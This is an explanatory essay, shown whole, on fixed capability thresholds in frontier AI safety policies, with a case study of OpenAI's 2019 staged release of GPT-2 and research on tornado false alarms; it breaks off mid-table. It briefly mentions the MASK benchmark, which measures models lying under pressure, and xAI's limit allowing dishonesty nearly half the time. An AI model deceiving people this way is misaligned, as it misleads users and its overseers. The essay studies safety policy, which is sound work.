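# The costs of fixed thresholds for AI risk: false alarms, anchoring and complacency after uneventful crossings

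## What a fixed threshold is and how it can mislead

A fixed threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a line set in advance so that crossing it will signal danger or trigger a planned response. The line can be something a model is able to do, a score on a test or an amount of computing power. Companies began to publish policies built on such lines in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in the December 2025 update of its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had safety policies and nine of them used capability thresholds. The best-known policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), tied tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what the company's models could do. It dates from September 2023, and Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers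 to publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

Thresholds are popular for good reasons, and the case against them is hard to understand without knowing what those are. It also requires careful wording, because "the model crossed the line and nothing happened" can mean that the threshold gave a false alarm, that safeguards prevented harm, or that harm was avoided by luck.

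### What the lines measure

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung sort thresholds by the quantity they measure. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on its provider. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because better data, better optimisation and new model designs can all raise capability without extra compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute only as a first filter, and Koessler and colleagues take the same view.

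A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a stated goal.

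Test scores turn such descriptions into numbers. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025) from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gives two clear examples. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a public benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

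Some release decisions also work as public warnings. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous to publish has publicly set a threshold, even if it never wrote one down. The standard example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. These decisions fit the definition only loosely, because the company may set the threshold on the same day the model reaches it.

None of these metrics measures harm. Other industries limit risk directly. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think such limits are ideal in principle but advise against relying on them for AI yet, because nobody can estimate AI risks well enough. So developers use stand-ins, which they connect to harm through a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what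 steps and with what capabilities. Capability is a closer stand-in than compute, but it still leaves out how many malicious people might use the model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. Because of any of these gaps, a model could cross a threshold without causing harm, or harm could occur while every model is below it.

### Why fix a line early

Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will if necessary delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

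His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that could advise someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

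Part of a fixed threshold's appeal is political. Someone who expects a model to cross it next year can sign in the hope of getting safeguards soon, and someone who expects that no model ever will can also sign, believing that the commitment will require little more than some testing. Engineers also know from the commitment what to prepare for. Anthropic has said that its security team and several others had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard by the time it had ASL-3 models.

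A company with a finished model and rivals close behind has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting criteria in advance may prevent motivated reasoning, in which people weigh the evidence to suit the conclusion they want. Their argument is about limits on risk, but it also applies to limits on capabilities. They caution that the company may instead be tempted to produce a conveniently low estimate of the risk.

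Fixed thresholds can also guard against drift. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, every increase in capability looks small, however large the total becomes. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, avoids this by comparing the help a model gives a novice with what tools available in 2021 could provide, a baseline that doesn't change as models improve.

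A published threshold also gives outsiders something to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in AI and in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. If the companies had promised only to be careful, there would have been little to score. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

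Lawyers would call this a choice between a rule and a standard. A rule fixes the answer beforehand (no faster than 50 kilometres an hour), while a standard states a value that somebody must apply afterwards (drive with reasonable care). xAI has tried both. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the two numerical limits. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect six months later without them, and the company's final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

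It is not obvious that safety lost much by the change. The MASK limit permitted a model to be dishonest almost half the time. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, had objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from a model whose aims diverge from those of its makers. A precise line through the wrong quantity protects nobody. Still, anyone with access to Grok could have run MASK and caught xAI breaking its word, and it is hard to see how an outsider could catch a company in breach of an overall judgment. (The limit on biology and chemistry questions was less open to checking, since xAI's benchmark for it was internal.)

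OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests how a fixed threshold can help. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model in development, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It was already pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it had put monitoring on every use of the model as an agent. The framework dated from December 2023, so nobody had to begin by arguing over whether such a capability mattered. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) then reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a hold on the company's largest planned run. The threshold only partly explains this slowdown, which OpenAI attributed to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as well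 as to Astra. The company also concluded that it needed an approach broader than its existing framework.

The phrase "cannot rule out" describes a grey zone in which tests can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Karnofsky (2024) anticipated this problem in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Easy tests reassure only as long as models fail them, so he proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. A model that passed even those might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way to tell, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. He also recommends a buffer, which deliberately brings safeguards into force early, when tests suggest that the capability is near.

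Karnofsky calls the current thresholds educated guesses to be refined over time, and warns that today's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He thinks thresholds are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He would even allow early voluntary commitments an escape clause for cases where a rival outside the agreement is close to building a more capable model. All of this is sensible, but a threshold protects against motivated reasoning only to the extent that whoever set it cannot reopen the argument, and if they cannot, any mistakes in the threshold will remain.

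### Four outcomes of an alarm

If a threshold is an alarm, it can go off or stay silent, and the danger can be there or not.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold triggered** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Threshold not triggered** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning or response triggered when the danger is absent. A miss is a real danger that arrives without triggering any threshold. For a given test, lowering the threshold makes misses rarer but false alarms more common, and raising it does the reverse.

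The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *M* be the harm from a miss, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should go off at a probability of 1 percent, and 99 in 100 of the warnings that only just qualify will be false. A well-placed threshold can therefore produce a long record of false alarms.

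This calculation leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in which each false alarm may make people less ready to respond to the next warning. If so, *F* has to include the damage to later warnings, and the threshold should be higher than the direct harm from a false alarm suggests. How much higher is an empirical question that depends on how people behave after false alarms.

### When a model crosses the line and nothing happens

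The table sorts events by danger, but observers see only harm. An uneventful crossing, in which a model passes a threshold and no visible harm follows, could therefore belong in more than one cell.

The threshold may have been too low, in which case the alarm was false. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, by Karnofsky's account, most tests in 2024 posed tasks much easier than the ones people feared. A model can answer questions about biological weapons and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one.

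An uneventful crossing may also mean that the safeguards worked, which would make it a hit rather than a false alarm. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI at first opened advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers, under the plan in its *Path to Astra*. Even if no disaster ever comes of this release, the threshold may have helped prevent one, so the absence of a disaster would not show that the threshold was pointless.

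Harm can also come late or go unseen. Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months to work, so a calm first few weeks would be little evidence about that threat. People also mostly use AI models in private. Third-party reports work fairly well on social media, where other users see the abuse, but xAI has pointed out that they are less useful for chatbots.

People may also have been lucky. A model might be capable of real help to an attacker in a year when no competent attacker happens to ask. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm and only by luck did not. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a capability is harmless. Suppose someone thinks a capability is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Their belief in the danger should fall from 50 percent to about 49 after one quiet year, and to about 37 after ten.

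A sceptic could fairly object that if an uneventful crossing is always credited to safeguards or luck, no crossing could ever show that a threshold was wrong. Judging the threshold therefore requires evidence beyond the absence of harm. Blocked attempts at misuse suggest that the safeguards helped. If comparable models have circulated for years without safeguards and without harm, the threshold was probably too low. Harder tests, run later, may show whether the model had the capability at all. Without such evidence, no one can say whether the crossing was a false alarm or a success.

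### The pull of the first figure

A threshold can mislead people before any model gets near it, through anchoring, the pull of an early figure or definition on later judgements even when that figure or definition is arbitrary or out of date. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants had to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. They watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then moved up or down from the wheel's number to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

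In another of their demonstrations, the participants supplied the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to people multiplying the first few terms and then adjusting too little. This is perhaps closer to what happens with a safety threshold, because such thresholds often begin as unfinished calculations.

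It is uncertain how far either result applies to AI policy. The participants were individuals making one-off guesses, whereas companies and legislatures can revise a threshold over months and with expert advice. The wheel's number also carried no information, while a threshold usually reflects a considered view, so staying near it can be reasonable. The experiments make anchoring a plausible explanation for why a threshold persists, but establishing it in a particular case would require evidence that people kept to an early threshold after the reasons for it had gone.

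Critics of rigid thresholds argue that they can damage credibility. When a threshold is crossed and nothing happens, the public takes it for a false alarm, whatever the real reason, and pays less attention to the next warning. Critics also argue that a threshold set early anchors policy to a threat model that was wrong from the start or has since become outdated.

The last criticism is that fixed thresholds can lead people to neglect unlisted risks. Testing, money and attention go to the dangers on the list, and a danger that nobody listed can grow without crossing any threshold. Another observation by Tversky and Kahneman suggests why this happens: people judge the risk of an expedition by imagining what might go wrong, and may grossly underestimate it if some dangers do not come to mind. Companies also disagree about what belongs on the list. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful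 manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework.

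## GPT-2 in 2019: a warning followed by no visible harm

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. One prompt described scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation gave the unicorns four horns and introduced Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz.

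AI researchers at the time expected one another to release their models publicly. OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The full model had 1.5 billion.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model out of concern that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The post listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing as possible misuses, along with "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss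 the implications of such systems.

That post does not use the word "dangerous". The Independent's report on it a day later, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), attributed that judgement to OpenAI. The newspaper repeated the phrase when the full model came out in November, in *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019).

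OpenAI had some part in the February headlines, which presented as fact a risk that the company had described as possible. The Next Web traced them to an email that OpenAI had sent to selected journalists under embargo, although the email used the same careful wording as the post. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the approach on the day of the announcement in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He said that most lawn mower makers would not open a press campaign by announcing that their mower leaks a little oil, and that OpenAI had more or less done that. He thought journalists felt that the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he wanted to see whether a better discussion would follow.

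### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and called its plan "staged release". It would release increasingly large models, watching how people used each one before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and the full model in November.

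Meanwhile OpenAI and four outside research groups studied the larger versions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed what GPT-2 wrote. In results OpenAI reported in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of 10 for the three larger models: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one.

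OpenAI's response to these findings changed with the comparison it made. In August the results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said the scores made it more inclined to release the full model, which was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. That comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a release adds only the difference between the new model and what people can already get. But a developer that judges each release this way can accept a large increase through a series of small ones. The full model scored 0.84 points above the version released in May, more than four times the gap OpenAI considered in November, and nobody had said beforehand what score would be too high.

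To study extremist use of GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on material from four ideologies and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Suppose, for example, one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of the articles people wrote. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

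OpenAI also looked for misuse and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This was weaker evidence about the full model than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months, and OpenAI admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

### Objections and a defence

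Many researchers had been hostile from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the prevailing view among specialists in language processing, which was that the model was nothing special and OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. VentureBeat named François Chollet, founder of the Keras programming library, among the critics, and noted that outsiders could not fully verify the results. Another researcher, Delip Rao, objected that the words "too dangerous" had come "without a lot of thought or experimentation", a remark Gizmodo repeated in November.

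Some of the anger was about academic etiquette. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane quotes researchers who resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. He also notes that a lab that warns about a powerful new capability appears to be claiming credit for it, because the capability is a scientific achievement as well as a risk.

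Some researchers also worried that overstatement would make later warnings less credible. One whom Shevlane quotes, writing in 2020 and not about GPT-2 in particular, used the phrase "crying wolf" and predicted that people would stop taking the field seriously if it warned of general AI at every breakthrough. Another compared overstatement to running up credit card debt with the public's trust. Both were predictions, and neither researcher offered evidence that trust had fallen.

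The critics also disputed that GPT-2 marked a boundary. One of them joked on Twitter that the model's perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On that test, built from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had improved the record from 18.3 to 17.48. But on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a word that can be guessed only from a longer passage, it cut the record from 99 to 8.6, while humans score around 1 to 2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision, relied on the LAMBADA result. The size of the advance therefore depended on the test, and neither test measured how useful GPT-2 would be to a propagandist.

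The most practical objection was that others could copy the model. GPT-2's predecessor had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard estimated that 80 processors should be able to train it in the same time. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but small organisations trying to defend against such a campaign could not.

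Howard still saw some merit in the delay. Computer security researchers normally warn the people affected by a flaw before they publish its details, and he did not want AI researchers to adopt a laxer custom. He ended up undecided because release would bring misuse sooner, but withholding would leave fewer defences and less public understanding. Vanya Cohen, who had by then copied the model himself, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

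OpenAI's best defence didn't depend on GPT-2 being very harmful. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the decision was partly symbolic. Cameron argued that progress was rapid, and that if researchers did not begin to change their publishing habits now, "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready when it mattered. Clark made a similar case to MIT Technology Review, saying that a field that might one day build human-level AI would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was producing one because the field had none.

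The magazine found that even some people who doubted the danger sympathized with this. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity around it.

The rehearsal argument also explains why OpenAI completed its staged release. By November other groups had released larger models, so holding back the last version would have offered little protection. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the community a complete test case.

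### The copies

The first serious test of the plan was Grover, a model announced in late May by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They had trained it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Readers rated its propaganda-style articles as more trustworthy than similar articles written by people. The team did not post the largest version online, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching the web for their names.

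In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Clark spoke to him about disinformation campaigns, including Russia's during its annexation of Crimea, and Leahy came away still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, and that what mattered was a custom of caution for the systems that came later. Leahy reversed his decision on the spot. (His model also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.)

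On August 20th OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, who had been graduate students together at Brown University, released one called OpenGPT-2. Google donated computing time worth $500,000 for the project, but Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose users could specify the kind of text they wanted, including the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

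Hugging Face, then a maker of conversational AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule, though it said it thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept malicious actors from getting a comparable model for about four to seven months.

### Clark's second thoughts

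Five years after the announcement, Clark, by then at Anthropic, went back over the list of misuses. He wrote in *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, that everything on the list had happened, but "mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The effects also seemed to him less significant than OpenAI had feared. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content by people trying to make money online.

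Clark's explanation is that he and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organisations had OpenAI's level of skill. Misuse grew when simple tools such as ChatGPT let anyone use the technology. Clark also concedes much of Rao's complaint, acknowledging that OpenAI had run a study of synthetic news but no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

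Clark also suspects that withholding the model backfired. He thinks the slow release provoked people into building Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if the company had simply published GPT-2. Shevlane's interviews partly support this. The Grover and OpenGPT-2 teams wanted to study GPT-2 more than to defy OpenAI, and started building their own models after failing to get adequate access. Leahy's account is closer to Clark's. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made the project "much cooler". Google supplied computing for all of these projects, and had its own reasons to help, since large language models showed off its chips.

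Even if Clark is right, the number of copies is a poor measure of whether the delay failed. If OpenAI had published everything in February, fewer people would have copied GPT-2, but anyone who wanted to misuse it could have downloaded it that same day. Safety depended on when a model of that quality became freely available, and withholding GPT-2 delayed that by some months.

Those months mattered less as training got cheaper. Clark cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, and by his rough calculation the same job cost $250 in 2024. The price fell 200-fold, halving about every eight months. He concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast, but the figures support only the narrower claim that nobody can keep a particular level of capability scarce for long. A developer can still control its newest model while few others can afford to match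 it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, GPT-2's far more expensive successor, by offering it through an online service instead of as a download.

The GPT-2 case is good evidence for Clark's view that people who understand a technology can often foresee its uses, but are poor at predicting when they will arrive, on what scale and with how much harm. His conclusions about policy need evidence beyond GPT-2. He had grown wary of licences for AI developers, a worldwide halt and new bureaucracies, because governments seldom give back powers. The events of 2019 aren't evidence of this, since one company acted voluntarily for nine months and then stopped. Clark's example of a lasting burden is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he thinks discouraged the building of reactors.

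If experts cannot say when a danger will arrive, it may come sooner than they expect as well as later. Clark accepts that strict regulation may prove necessary if AI keeps improving as its developers predict. He still backs without reservation the original GPT-2 post's proposal that governments systematically track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Such tracking is useful whether the danger comes earlier or later than forecast.

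### Why nothing happened

A false alarm fits the evidence about GPT-2 itself better than the other possible explanations for an uneventful crossing. From November 2019 anyone could download the full model, and OpenAI could no longer restrict it. If GPT-2 was capable of the damage OpenAI feared, people had years to use it that way. Yet Clark, who had good reason to look for vindication, attributes the misuse mainly to later systems. His is only one account, and spammers do not publish their methods, so some misuse probably went unseen, but it would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

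Safeguards can explain the absence of visible harm for at most the first few months. OpenAI delayed the release, but it did not report stopping any attempt at misuse. No defence developed during the delay was strong enough to explain why visible harm did not follow later. Shevlane doubts that websites would pay to run everything through a detector, or that detectors would keep up as models improved.

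Luck is harder to rule out, but it is not a very plausible explanation. It would require that GPT-2 could do serious harm and that nobody competent who had access to it over several years tried to use it that way. The Cornell and Middlebury studies showed that the model could produce believable articles and propaganda. But people were already writing both without it, and OpenAI said GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample.

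The remaining possibility is that the harm was delayed, which fits large language models as a class better than it fits GPT-2 itself. OpenAI said it was concerned about "large language models", which it expected to keep improving, and the misuses it listed did later occur. As a warning about the class, the announcement was early. But this defence has limits, because almost any false alarm about a weak technology can be excused by pointing to a stronger successor, and a warning that comes years ahead does little to help people decide when to act.

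OpenAI may still have been right to wait. The false alarm kept the larger models from most researchers for several months, and a fairly small chance of serious harm could justify that. The effect on the credibility of later warnings is harder to estimate. People were still citing GPT-2 in 2026 as a reason to discount the warnings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but in the months after GPT-2's full release, large companies became, if anything, more cautious. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot model, citing unfinished work on safety and bias. Microsoft did not share the weights of a language model more than ten times the size of GPT-2, which Cameron attributed to worries about text generation. Fear of bad publicity may have influenced these decisions more than belief in the danger did.

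*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release, although the method depends on keeping the unreleased version secure. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked after 12 days.

### A judgement that others turned into a line

GPT-2 did not cross a fixed threshold, because OpenAI had not set one. Its 2018 charter predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but named no capability that would trigger this. By Cameron's account, the decision grew out of staff trying the model and becoming alarmed. Cameron remembered sitting in an airport around the turn of the year, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and realising how good the system had become. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related model and listed writing long,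 realistic articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff also wanted to raise the risks before somebody else released such a system in the usual way.

The later stages followed no clearer rule. In May OpenAI said it had considered each model's ease of use, how soon others might copy it, evidence of misuse, demand for good uses, and expert advice, but it did not say how much each factor counted. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its partners, might change its plans, but it did not say what would be enough.

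GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence against fixed thresholds, because OpenAI used its discretion throughout and still raised what was probably a false alarm. With a threshold, the company would at least have had to decide, before seeing the results, what credibility score or detection rate it could not accept, and critics like Rao would have had something definite to test. But OpenAI might easily have chosen a bad threshold, because people knew so little about the link between convincing text and actual harm.

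Other developers ended up with something like a threshold, measured in parameters. AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, reasoning that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2, and Hugging Face also based its limit on the size of OpenAI's latest release. Shevlane questions whether size was the right thing to match, since Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news. Parameter counts were easy to compare but were a poor guide to how well a model could deceive a reader.

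## What false alarms do to later responses: tornadoes, near misses and the 2009 influenza pandemic

Nobody has measured how OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 affected how people received later warnings about AI, and a single case could hardly settle the question. Tornado warnings provide far more cases. The US National Weather Service issues them every year across much of the country, and about three in four are false alarms. If false alarms make people more likely to ignore warnings, the effect should be visible in what Americans do when a tornado is coming.

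### Tornado warnings and hurricane evacuations

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with high and low false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). They held constant other influences on casualties, such as the strength of the tornado and how far ahead the warning came. A rise in the ratio of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

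These effects are large. If the Weather Service warned more readily, it would catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms, and warning less readily would do the reverse. Simmons and Sutter concluded that neither change would reduce casualties, because the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out.

Casualty figures are indirect evidence, though, because they do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

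In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 residents of counties that had been under a tornado warning within the past month. They asked what people had actually done and matched the answers to each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The odds of acting were about 18 percent lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

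Nearly two-thirds of residents in the same study rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. Once the analysis controlled for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings. It is not obvious how false alarms could have made people complacent if people had barely noticed them, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the link to complacency.

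Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in twelve south-eastern states, the region where most American tornado deaths occur. The false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged 87 to 88 percent and did not predict whether they had gone to a safe place or collected supplies after a past alert. The estimates showed more action where false alarms were more common, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance.

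These respondents were no better informed than Trainor's. On average they guessed that the ratio was 39 percent, and their guesses were unrelated to their counties' records. Those who thought false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent agreed that they would second-guess them. People may flatter themselves when they answer such questions, but the feelings they reported were consistent with their answers. When a warning proved false, they felt much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, than they had felt during the warning.

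Hurricane Bertha in 1996 is closer to a case of a single failed warning. Some South Carolina residents evacuated ahead of the storm, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how people responded when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Robin Dillon, who researches decisions about risk at Georgetown University, describes their study in *Close encounters*. Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect, and the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in decisions about Fran.

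None of this evidence supports the strong version of the cry-wolf story, in which people stop listening after a few false alarms. Americans in tornado country live with a high false-alarm ratio, and researchers still disagree over whether it weakens their response at all. Part of the explanation may be what people count as a false alarm. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41 percent described a false alarm as a reasonable forecast that did not come true, and 35 percent described it as a warning given without good cause. People have little reason to blame the forecaster unless the warning lacked good cause.

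This tolerance may not extend to false alarms about AI, because a failed warning about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened may persuade people that it never will. People in Alabama already know that tornadoes happen, so a false alarm doesn't make them doubt that tornadoes exist.

### Advice with and without a probability

In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in full. The participants were psychology students at the University of Washington, and each made the decision for 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000. Leaving the roads bare cost nothing unless the temperature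 fell to freezing, which brought a $5,000 penalty. To minimize average losses, a player had to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20 percent or more.

LeClerc varied how readily a computerised aid recommended salt. For some groups, it recommended salt at a 10 percent chance of freezing, and for others at 20, 30 or 40 percent. At each level, one group also saw the probability of freezing. A separate group received no advice and served as the baseline for measuring compliance. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference to players' decisions, and a higher score means that their decisions moved towards the advice. After exclusions, 354 players remained in the analysis.

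| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

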